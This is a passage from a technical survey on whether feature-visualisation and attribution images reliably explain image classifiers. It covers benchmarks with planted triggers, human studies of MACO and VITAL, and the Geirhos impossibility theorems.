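They planted the faults by training the network further on slightly altered data. For a patch trigger, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley, into 1 of every 3,000 images and changed the label, so that the network learned to label any image with a smiley as a bullfrog. For a style trigger, they redrew the whole image in a texture such as elephant skin or jellybeans. For a natural trigger, they only relabelled photographs that already contained a certain object, for example labelling photographs with a fork as cicadas. They planted four triggers of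 each type. After this training, the network gave the planted label to 92–98% of test images with a patch, 82–100% of those with a style and 31–43% of those with a natural trigger.

The researchers first tried 16 attribution methods on images containing the patch triggers and compared each map with the patch's true position. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector. Five others, including the plain gradient, beat the detector on average, but only slightly. Most of the methods therefore did a poor job of highlighting a cue that the network certainly used, whereas maps in the watermark experiment had highlighted one it did not use.

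Nine tools then had to reconstruct each trigger without any image that contained it. They had the network and the class that the fault produced. Each tool made 100 images per fault, and the researchers kept the ten with the best scores on the tool's own objective. A separate group of 100 people judged each tool's images, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine. For every fault, they chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the triggers of each type:

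| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier images for the class logit | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Fourier images for hidden neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| CPPN images for the class logit | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| CPPN images for hidden neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level patches, made singly | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
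| Feature-level patches, from a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine tools together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The first two rows use the 2017 Fourier parametrisation, and people who saw those images did no better than guessing. A CPPN is a small network that calculates the colour at each position, which favours smooth shapes. Storing the image this way tripled the score for the class logit with the same target. TABOR searches for a trigger while penalising its size. An adversarial patch is a picture that changes the label of any photograph it is pasted onto. Feature-level patches have the same purpose but come from an image generator, so they look more like objects. SNAFUE searches real images for those that activate the network much as these patches do.

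Some results were far from the averages. With CPPN images for the class logit, 97% of people identified the smiley but only 1% identified the strawberry. For the fork, 98% of people chose the right answer with feature-level patches made individually, compared with 1% with patches from the retrained generator. A score of 1% is far below guessing, so the images must have led people to a wrong option. Someone with only one tool's images and no answer key could not have known whether the images were helpful or misleading. Using all nine tools gave the best average, but it was not significantly better than the best single tool.

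No tool was reliable for style triggers, and the best result was TABOR's 45% for the jellybeans trigger. A style changes the texture of the entire image, so there is no separate object for a tool to draw or a person to recognise.

Images for hidden neurons did no better than images for the class logit, and with CPPNs they did worse. This result may not apply to tracing a class back to its features from a puzzling map, because the researchers chose the neurons differently. They doubled each neuron's activation on validation photographs and kept the ten neurons that raised the class logit most. Few of those photographs would have contained the trigger, so this favoured neurons that detect the ordinary class. A researcher who starts from a puzzling map already has a photograph that contains the cue, and can choose the channels that contributed in the highlighted region, a method the benchmark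 did not test.

The 49% may also be optimistic because real investigators have no list of eight options to choose from. In addition, networks tend to learn planted faults strongly, so Casper and colleagues expect that real faults may be much harder to find.

### Human studies of MACO and VITAL

That benchmark did not include MACO, which holds an image's frequencies fixed, or VITAL, which imitates the activations of real photographs. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from tests of whether people understand the images they produce.

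Fel and colleagues tested MACO by repeating the covered-patch test with class logits instead of hidden channels. They used 19 classes, including peacock and broccoli, and three networks. The 174 participants saw MACO images with or without the transparency mask, images from the 2017 method, or no images. Compared with no images, MACO images with the mask roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, and those without it multiplied the odds by 2.5. If people without images were right 60% of the time, people with MACO images would be right about 75% of the time with the mask and 79% without it. The difference between the two MACO groups was not significant, and neither was the benefit of the 2017 images. Participants found the vision transformer harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

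In a pilot for this study, as in the original test, one square covered the most important spot and the other covered the least important, which was often background. With class logits, this made the task so easy that even people who saw no generated images were right 83% of the time. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved the second square onto another object or another part of the same object.

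Görgün and colleagues ran a similar test of VITAL with 42 people, four classes and nine hidden neurons of a ResNet50:

| Images | Correct for classes | Correct for hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| 2017 Fourier method | 90.48% | 87.30% |

The reported results include no group without images, so we can't tell how much any of the images helped. Given the MACO pilot, the 90% score for the oldest method suggests that the task was easy. The gaps between methods are also small. If each person gave one answer per method for the classes, 92.86% is 39 correct answers out of 42.

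In the larger study, 58 people rated how well an image matched a class name, rated how well an image for a hidden neuron matched photographs that activated it, and described an image in their own words without knowing the class. VITAL did best on all three tasks. A language model scored how close each description was in meaning to the class name, on a scale where 1 is identical, and VITAL's median was more than 0.2 above that of its competitors. Participants still struggled with complex scenes such as an ambulance, and the images for "scorpion" and "water snake" from one vision transformer did not clearly show the animal.

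These results are good evidence that VITAL's images are easier to recognise. But a participant who correctly wrote "arm" for a dumbbell would lose points, as with UNBOX's "typing" for "space bar". The MACO test has a related weakness, since someone who recognises a peacock in the generated image can look for the peacock in the photograph. Neither study included a network with a known shortcut.

Automated scores can't replace tests with people. Casper and colleagues also showed their images to CLIP, which had to choose from the same options as the people. Its average confidence in the right answer was 21% for the Fourier images of the class logit, where people performed at chance, but only 6% for the feature-level patches made individually, where people did best. This is a reason for caution about VITAL's high CLIP scores.

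### Clear pictures and correct ones

Fel and colleagues themselves say that a realistic image does not necessarily explain a network well. Two of Görgün and colleagues' additional experiments show how an image's realism can differ from how well it explains the network.

In the first, they mixed photographs from other classes into the reference set that VITAL imitates. With 20 such photographs, the share of generated images that CLIP assigned to the intended class fell from 66.62% to 47.30%. The unchanged ResNet50 still classified 99.93% of the images correctly. So the references shaped much of what made the images recognisable, and the network's own classifications did not reveal the problem.

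In the second, they weighted the activations by their estimated relevance to the class, which VITAL normally does only for hidden neurons. The image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, no longer had a stem but kept the cap and its colour. People find a whole mushroom easier to understand, but if the relevance scores are right, the network hardly uses the stem. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an image that people can interpret and one that is faithful to the network. The image without the stem would be more useful for diagnosing a puzzling map, because it suggests testing whether the logit stays the same when the stem is covered.

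A wrong explanation can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* describes experiments in which people who had studied uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people who had received none.

### Confirmation bias and hand-picked examples

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and trust whatever fits an existing belief, as when a viewer sees an arm in a smear after reading the label "dumbbell". Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the first part of their study was the most susceptible to this bias because participants saw the class name.

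Confidence in an explanation doesn't guarantee that it is right. Colin and colleagues showed 377 people features of six vision transformers, illustrating each feature with a MACO image, nine natural examples and heat maps of those examples. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and their scores were scaled so that 50 was chance. Others described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. DINOv2's features received the highest average confidence, 3.68, but the lowest location score, 71, and their descriptions agreed least with one another. A transformer of the same size trained on labels scored 86 for location, with an average confidence of 3.61. Features active in a small area were easier to interpret, though this finding is tentative because the study covered only six models. Everyone saw all three kinds of picture, so the study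 can't isolate what the MACO images contributed.

Asking several people who do not know the class, as suggested for the dumbbell's arm, rules out an interpretation that only one person would make, but they can all make the same mistake, as most people evidently did with the strawberry. For its experiments on people, *Sparks of Explainability* used two plant families whose leaves cannot be told apart by shape, so that participants could not rely on their own idea of the difference. To reduce the bias, Fel and colleagues also recommend looking at the photograph crops on the *LENS Project* website alongside the generated images. This works better if the viewer interprets the generated image first.

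Hand-picked examples raise a similar worry, because researchers tend to publish the images that make sense. Borowski and colleagues compared channels selected as especially interpretable in the 2017 paper with channels chosen at random. Participants did slightly better on the selected ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18 for generated images). This is mildly reassuring, but an experiment with ten people could easily miss a moderate effect, and it tested only the choice of channel. Researchers can also select among images, for example by generating 20 for one class and publishing the one with an arm in it. Casper and colleagues avoided this by using the tool's own score to choose the ten images people saw.

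### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In most of these tests, the researchers knew what there was to find. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test images often contain the same misleading cue as the training images, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal an unknown shortcut. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that interpretability tools had found previously unknown faults in comparatively few cases.

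Their own method, SNAFUE, tries to find such faults automatically. They tested it on nine cases in which people had found, partly by trial and error, that pasting one natural image into another changes the label. Three of these came from the activation atlas study that produced the baseball example. SNAFUE found patches that worked in all nine cases. Most were similar to the ones people had found, but some were new. In a separate search, it found that pictures of cats can make a ResNet-18 mistake a photocopier for a printer. SNAFUE selected its patches from 265,457 images, so it can miss any cue that isn't among them, and its patches have the same limits as the pasted baseball.

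In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for sounds that recur in the moments important to a classifier's prediction, so that a person can listen and judge whether they belong to the class. They built datasets with and without a misleading correlation, which makes it possible to check for false alarms as well as missed shortcuts. Image studies could use the same control. The method reliably uncovered the shortcuts the classifiers had learned, such as using laughter to predict applause.

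## Whether synthetic images show how a network handles photographs

A person can describe a generated image correctly and still learn little about how the network handles photographs, because the image may raise the class score by activating a path through the network that no photograph activates. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated this possibility in *Don't trust your eyes* with an experiment and a set of proofs. Some of them had also run the studies in which people predicted a channel's response, but here they studied the network instead of the viewer.

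### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of cats have ears, paws and fur in common, so they should activate some of the same intermediate channels in a network. A good generated image for "cat" should activate those channels too. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues ran pairs of images through a network and compared their activations in each layer by Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values by size. For example, the lists (5, 1, 3) and (90, 10, 40) have a correlation of 1 because the first number is the largest and the second the smallest in both.

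For each layer they calculated three averages: r_same for two photographs of one class, r_diff for photographs of two different classes, and r_gen for a photograph and a generated image of the same class. The first two set the scale for the third:

(r_gen − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A scaled value of 1 means that generated cats resemble photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble one another. A value of 0 means that generated cats resemble photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes do. If r_same is 0.50, r_diff is 0.40 and r_gen is 0.42, the scaled value is (0.42 − 0.40)/(0.50 − 0.40) = 0.2.

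The researchers generated images for class logits because, unlike with hidden channels, they could be sure what each logit was supposed to respond to. They used the 2017 method on Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). The largest layer has 802,816 activations, and comparing all the photographs in the ImageNet validation set would have taken about 1,800 years. So they picked ten classes at random, generated ten images for each and compared a sample of the pairs, leaving out photographs that the network misclassified.

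The scaled value stayed near 0 for the first two thirds of the layers, so in those layers photographs of a class were about as similar to the images generated for that class as to photographs of flowers or pizza. The value rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

The rise in similarity towards the end is weak evidence that the network handles generated images like photographs. The search had raised the class logit, so activations in the layers just before it were bound to resemble those for photographs of the class to some extent, whatever happened in earlier layers. A mismatch in the first layers matters little, since an image can show a cat in unusual colours. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because earlier research had found channels there for complex patterns and parts of objects. If ears in a generated image had the same effect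 as ears in a photograph, the similarity should have risen in those layers.

A reviewer objected that any unfamiliar picture might fail such a test, and the researchers repeated the analysis with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In both collections, photographs of one class resembled each other far more than ImageNet photographs resembled the generated images, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result. The generated images might still be much less familiar to the network than anything in NINCO, but that would do little to support using them.

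The scale exaggerates small differences when r_same and r_diff are close. If r_same is 0.50 and r_diff is 0.48, an image with r_gen = 0.49 scores 0.5 and one with r_gen = 0.47 scores −0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers in which the gap was below 0.01, but a gap of 0.02 is not much better. The correlation also compares activations position by position. Photographs usually have their object near the middle, whatever its class, while generated images often repeat a pattern across the frame, so part of the low score may reflect layout rather than features.

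Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This conclusion is broad for evidence from ten classes, one older network and one way of generating images, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results. But the evidence is hard to dismiss for the 2017 method on Inception-V1. Anyone interpreting a class image made with that method and network should assume that much of the network's processing of it differs from its processing of photographs.

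### Why passing is not enough

An image that fails the check gives a reason for distrust, but one that passes may still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every cow stands on grass. Suppose a unit responds only to the grass, and its generated image shows a realistic cow on a meadow. The image would pass because it activates the network much as the photographs do, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. A picture of bare grass would explain the unit better but would probably score lower, because it lacks everything else the photographs share.

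Natural examples pass the check automatically because they are photographs, yet this problem first arose with them, in the example of the bird and its branch. The check measures whether an image produces typical activations, and many typical activations have no effect on the output under study.

### What the highest and lowest points reveal

The proofs concern a different question: how much could anyone conclude from generated images if the search worked perfectly? Geirhos and colleagues treat a class score or a channel's activation as a function f. Its input x is an image of d colour values between 0 and 1, and its output is also a number between 0 and 1. A perfect method would find the image with the lowest output, the image with the highest, and both values:

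Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Someone then uses these four items to predict f for other images. Any rule they use, whether a formula or a person's judgement, is a decoder, D, and D(Φ(f)) is the resulting guess about the whole function. The error, ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞, is the largest difference between f and the guess on any image.

Proposition 1 describes a very lazy decoder. It always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and the highest value, and its error is never more than half the range:

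‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

For an output that runs from 0.2 to 1, this decoder predicts 0.6 for every photograph without using the images, and is never wrong by more than 0.4.

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better. Take any decoder D and any function f from one of several broad families, such as neural networks. The same family then contains a function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

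‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The two functions have identical visualisations, so nobody who has only these can tell which one they are dealing with.

Two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1 show why. Let x measure how much of a pair of ski trousers is visible in a picture, and let two networks score "shovel" by

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Both networks' scores rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so both have the visualisation (0, 1, 0, 1), with no trousers for the lowest score and complete trousers for the highest. When half the trousers are visible, the first network gives 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 and the second gives 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999. The decoder has the same four numbers for both networks, so it must make the same prediction. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by about 0.5 for both, while a prediction of 0.9 is wrong by about 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

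The decoder can't even determine whether the score is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Theorem 2 extends this result to the same broad families.

The proof itself uses functions made of straight line segments. With the same endpoints, these are max(0, 2x − 1) and min(1, 2x), which equal exactly 0 and 1 at x = 0.5. A tiny neural network can compute either function, so the counterexamples are not far-fetched. The second function has the same shape as the car score, where one visible wheel was enough.

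The invented logits for the dumbbell have this structure too. Under all three readings of the arm, a dumbbell with an arm scored 10 and an empty room scored 2, the highest and lowest values. The readings differed on a dumbbell without an arm, which scored 2, 7 or 10. A perfect pair of generated images would therefore fit all three readings, and only a picture of a dumbbell on its own could show which one is right.

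Prediction becomes possible only when one already knows a great deal about the function:

| What one knows about f | Can one predict f(x) as closely as one likes? | Can one tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
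| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is linear in several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no method works for the whole family, though some functions in it may still be predictable. For convex functions, which never curve downwards, the guaranteed error in the theorem shrinks from half the range to a quarter. In the example, if the score has to rise from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and its slope may not exceed 1, only the straight line fits, so f(0.5) must be 0.5. With a slope limit of 2, both of the functions made of straight lines fit again. Ordinary classifiers can have very steep slopes, as adversarial examples show. Networks trained to resist such examples tend to have gentler slopes, so generated images should be somewhat more trustworthy for them.

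Two linear functions can share a minimum and a maximum point yet differ elsewhere. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) they give 1 and 0. If the search includes the squared penalty used by Simonyan and colleagues, the best image for a linear model is proportional to its weights, so it shows which inputs matter and by how much. Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could solve this problem for linear functions in this way. This is a rare case of a penalty making the image more informative about the network, but real classifiers are far from linear.

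### How far the theorems reach

Although the theorems rule out a guarantee of success, participants in the earlier study correctly predicted channels' responses from generated images far more often than chance. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because their way of reading the images may have suited those particular channels. It would then fail for other functions with the same images, and Geirhos and colleagues know of no way for a viewer to tell beforehand whether it will work for a given channel.

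It is an open question how often real networks contain the awkward kind of function. One family in the theorem consists of trained networks, but it allows any training data, and the proof chooses data that would produce each counterexample. Someone investigating an ImageNet classifier knows which photographs it learned from. If many of them show half-visible trousers, always labelled "shovel", x¹⁰ becomes an unlikely candidate. The theorems leave out this background knowledge, which is probably what makes generated images useful in practice. Working out how much it helps would require knowing which functions training tends to produce, and the researchers expect that to involve solving some large problems in learning theory.

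If simple functions are easier to explain, people should do better on channels that behave more linearly. The researchers tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 by starting the search from photographs and measuring how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). But the link weakened over the full 512 steps, and a second measure of linearity had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02). The researchers call this evidence preliminary, which seems right.

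The impossibility theorems apply to photographs as well as to generated images, because two functions can share their ten most activating photographs and differ widely on the eleventh.

The theorems favour feature visualisation in one respect, because they assume that the search finds the true maximum. Görgün and colleagues compared images generated for 90 hidden neurons of a ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. The probability that a generated image activated the neuron more strongly than one of these photographs was 0.31 for the 2017 Fourier method, 0.26 for MACO and 0.56 for VITAL. With the two older methods, the photograph usually activated the neuron more strongly, so the search had not found the true maximum.

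In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) responded to an early version of the paper by arguing that the theoretical objection applies to every form of evaluation. Two models can perform identically on a test set and still differ on some future photograph, yet nobody gives up test sets for that reason. They are right that a test set offers no guarantee either, but a randomly drawn one supports a statistical estimate of how the model will do on similar photographs. The two most extreme images support no such estimate because they are far from a random sample.

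### Images that activate the network like photographs

Tagade and Rumbelow also responded to the experiment by generating images that pass the check. Like the 2017 method, theirs maximises the class logit, but it changes the pixels directly instead of the Fourier coefficients. It starts from noise and adjusts the image until all classes are about equally likely. Then it raises the logit of the chosen class while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly scaling, rotating and shifting the image.

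These random changes are much larger than those in the 2017 recipe. The researchers tried 125 combinations on the class "goldfish" and kept the one whose image produced activations most similar to those of goldfish photographs. The chosen combination rescales the image by up to 30%, rotates it by up to 180 degrees and shifts it by up to half its width.

For the test they took 11 random classes, which did not include the goldfish. They averaged the activations of 100 photographs per class and measured the rank correlation between this average and single images:

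| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

These averages correspond to about 1.4 and 1.6 on the scale where 1 is same-class similarity. The 2017 method did much worse on the three ResNet-18 classes for which the paper shows its images, scoring 0.33 for a mosquito net, 0.22 for an Alaskan malamute and 0.31 for a flute. All three scores are below the average for photographs of the wrong class.

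The advantage varied across layers. In 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 layers of InceptionV1, the generated images were at least as close to the class average as photographs were, measured by rank correlation. Measured by the sum of absolute differences between activations, they were closer in 55 of 67 and 150 of 223 layers, respectively.

This is good evidence that maximising a logit does not inevitably produce unnatural activations. It also suggests that the 2017 method's settings contributed a lot to its failure. However, a value above 1 is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging over 100 photographs removes the background and composition particular to each one. Lacking such details can bring a generated image closer to the average than any photograph is, while also making it look less like a photograph. In the unscaled results, all three similarities are close together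 through most of the network and separate clearly only near the end, so scaling magnifies small differences.

The researchers also tuned their settings using the same measure they later reported. They tuned on a different class, so the result is not circular, and the settings evidently work beyond that class. Still, once a method is optimised for a high score, the score is weaker evidence that its images explain the network, as the example of the cow on grass shows.

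Tagade and Rumbelow therefore also tested whether the images lead to correct predictions. The ResNet-18 image for "academic gown" showed a prominent light-skinned face. They predicted that the network would recognise gowns better on light-skinned people, and collected 50 pictures from the internet for each of two groups:

| Pictures of people in academic gowns | Accuracy | Average probability of "academic gown" |
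|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 |

The 12.5-point difference is in the predicted direction, but with 50 pictures in each group its standard error is about nine points, so chance alone could easily produce it. Tagade and Rumbelow also report that lighter-skinned people are over-represented in the training photographs. That imbalance makes the hypothesis more plausible but does not by itself show that the network is biased.

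The second prediction did better. The image for "mortarboard", the flat cap worn at graduations, contained a much weaker face than the one for "academic gown". The researchers inferred that adding a face to a mortarboard would push the network towards "academic gown", and chose test pictures with no gown in them:

| Pictures of mortarboards | Accuracy | Probability of "mortarboard" | Probability of "academic gown" |
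|---|---|---|---|
| Without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| With a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

A face might lower the accuracy just by taking up space or making the cap smaller, but that probably wouldn't raise the probability of one particular class from 0.05 to 0.25. This result supports the hypothesis well, and pasting the same face into the pictures without one would strengthen the evidence. The two cases don't give a success rate, since the paper does not say how many other images the researchers looked at before choosing them.

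### Later runs of the check

Geirhos and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a new visualisation method run their check on it. *Feature Accentuation* did so for images that start from a photograph, and again found that conventional generated images did badly. The result depended heavily on the strength of the penalty that ties the new image to the photograph. Without the penalty, the activations drifted towards those of conventional generated images. With a very strong penalty, they matched photographs closely in the early layers but less well in the later ones. A moderate penalty gave the best overall score.

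*Feature Accentuation* reports that, at that setting, the images' activations followed patterns found in other photographs of the class, not only those of the photograph each image came from. This is encouraging because it suggests the method did not score well merely by leaving the photograph almost unchanged. However, the score depends so strongly on this one setting that it partly reflects the choice of setting.

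To evaluate VITAL, Görgün and colleagues examined only the last hidden layer. They plotted its activations for photographs and generated images of five dog breeds on a two-dimensional map. The photographs formed five clusters. Images from the 2017 Fourier method all landed on a single point away from these clusters. VITAL's images landed in the middle of the correct clusters, as expected, since VITAL imitates the activations of real photographs. It is less clear that they would pass the layer-by-layer check, because the rank correlation depends on where in the image an activation occurs, which VITAL ignores.

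More surprisingly, images from DeepInversion, an older method that also imitates activation statistics, fell in the right clusters on the map too, although the researchers could hardly recognise a dog in them. So an image can have natural activations, at least near the output, and be nearly useless to a person. An image can also look natural without having natural activations, because priors can make it look natural without regard to the network.

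Some recent work measures naturalness with a separate network. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) compared generated and real tissue images using features extracted by separate pathology models, such as UNI. A small distance means that UNI extracts similar features from both. The classifier used to generate the images may still process them quite differently from real tissue, which can only be checked by comparing its own activations.

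According to Zhou and colleagues, activating a feature strongly often conflicts with staying close to natural images. A method that optimises only for naturalness returns generic pictures that no longer show the feature. Their sampling method is meant to balance the two aims. Geirhos and colleagues suggest two directions for future work. One is to move away from pure maximisation, as this sampling method does. The other is to build networks simple enough for their extremes to be informative.

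### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues recommend synthetic images for exploratory use, as a source of hypotheses, but advise against confirmatory use, as evidence that a hypothesis is true. For example, an image might suggest that the presence of a face makes the network more likely to label a mortarboard "academic gown", which a researcher could then test. If the image is misleading, the researcher loses only the time spent on that test, whereas treating the image as evidence would carry the error into the conclusion.

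This distinction makes the theorems a much weaker objection to using generated images to diagnose a puzzling map. They show that an image can't guarantee a prediction about photographs, but the procedure doesn't need that guarantee, because the researcher then tests the prediction on photographs. When Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the label changed to "great white shark", and that result would stand even if the generated image had been meaningless.

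Exploration is still only worth the effort if it produces good ideas often enough. The failed check matters here, because people are more likely to look for patterns that no photograph contains when an image produces unnatural activations. A worse problem is that testing can rule out a wrong hypothesis but cannot provide one that people never got from the image. People who used the 2017 method's images to look for planted faults did no better than chance, so they would have had little worth testing.

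People may not notice that they are using a generated image to confirm that a model is sound, especially when the image looks fine. Tagade and Rumbelow suggest that their method could be used to verify that a model has learned sensible features and will therefore work reliably in practice, which goes beyond what their experiments support. If a generated image of a dumbbell has no arm, the network may still use arms to recognise dumbbells, because the search may have reached a different peak. A second strategy for recognising the class may never appear in the generated images. Someone with control over a model can also alter it so that its generated images mislead while its accuracy barely changes, which is why Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on these images.

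They also recommend looking at natural examples alongside the generated images. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which cites their findings as a reason to question synthetic images, mentions an older suggestion to choose examples from the whole range of activations, not just the top. This would distinguish the two shovel networks, because an activation of 0.5 requires x ≈ 0.93 in the first and x ≈ 0.07 in the second. Photographs from the middle of the range would show almost complete trousers for the first network and barely a trouser leg for the second, although the extremes are identical.

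Choosing those photographs by a cut-off can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues point out that when few photographs activate a feature strongly, most of those above the cut-off are only just above it. Raising the cut-off slightly can then replace many of them and make the feature appear to mean something else. Taking a few photographs from each of several bands of activation strength makes what people see less dependent on one arbitrary cut-off.

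A synthetic image can correctly show what a network responds to even when it is far outside the natural range. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, generated images for a model that predicts activity in the human brain, where neuroscientists already know roughly what several regions respond to. The patterns became larger and more complex from the early to the later visual areas, which matches the known progression. For a region that responds to faces, the predicted activity was about four times as high for the generated images as for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent regard the generated images as exaggerated, adversarial stimuli, not typical examples. The model is not a classifier, however, and the comparison with known brain responses depends on what people saw in the images.

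A researcher investigating one puzzling map can also run a narrower check than the one across all layers. Suppose the boot channel contributed most to "lawnmower" in the highlighted region, and the generated image for "lawnmower" seems to contain a boot. The researcher can feed that image back into the network and measure the same channel's activation and gradient. If the channel is as active as it was for the photograph and its gradient is similar, the boots in the two images plausibly have the same effect on the "lawnmower" score. If the channel is inactive, the generated image reached its high score in some other way, and the apparent boot in it doesn't help explain the map.
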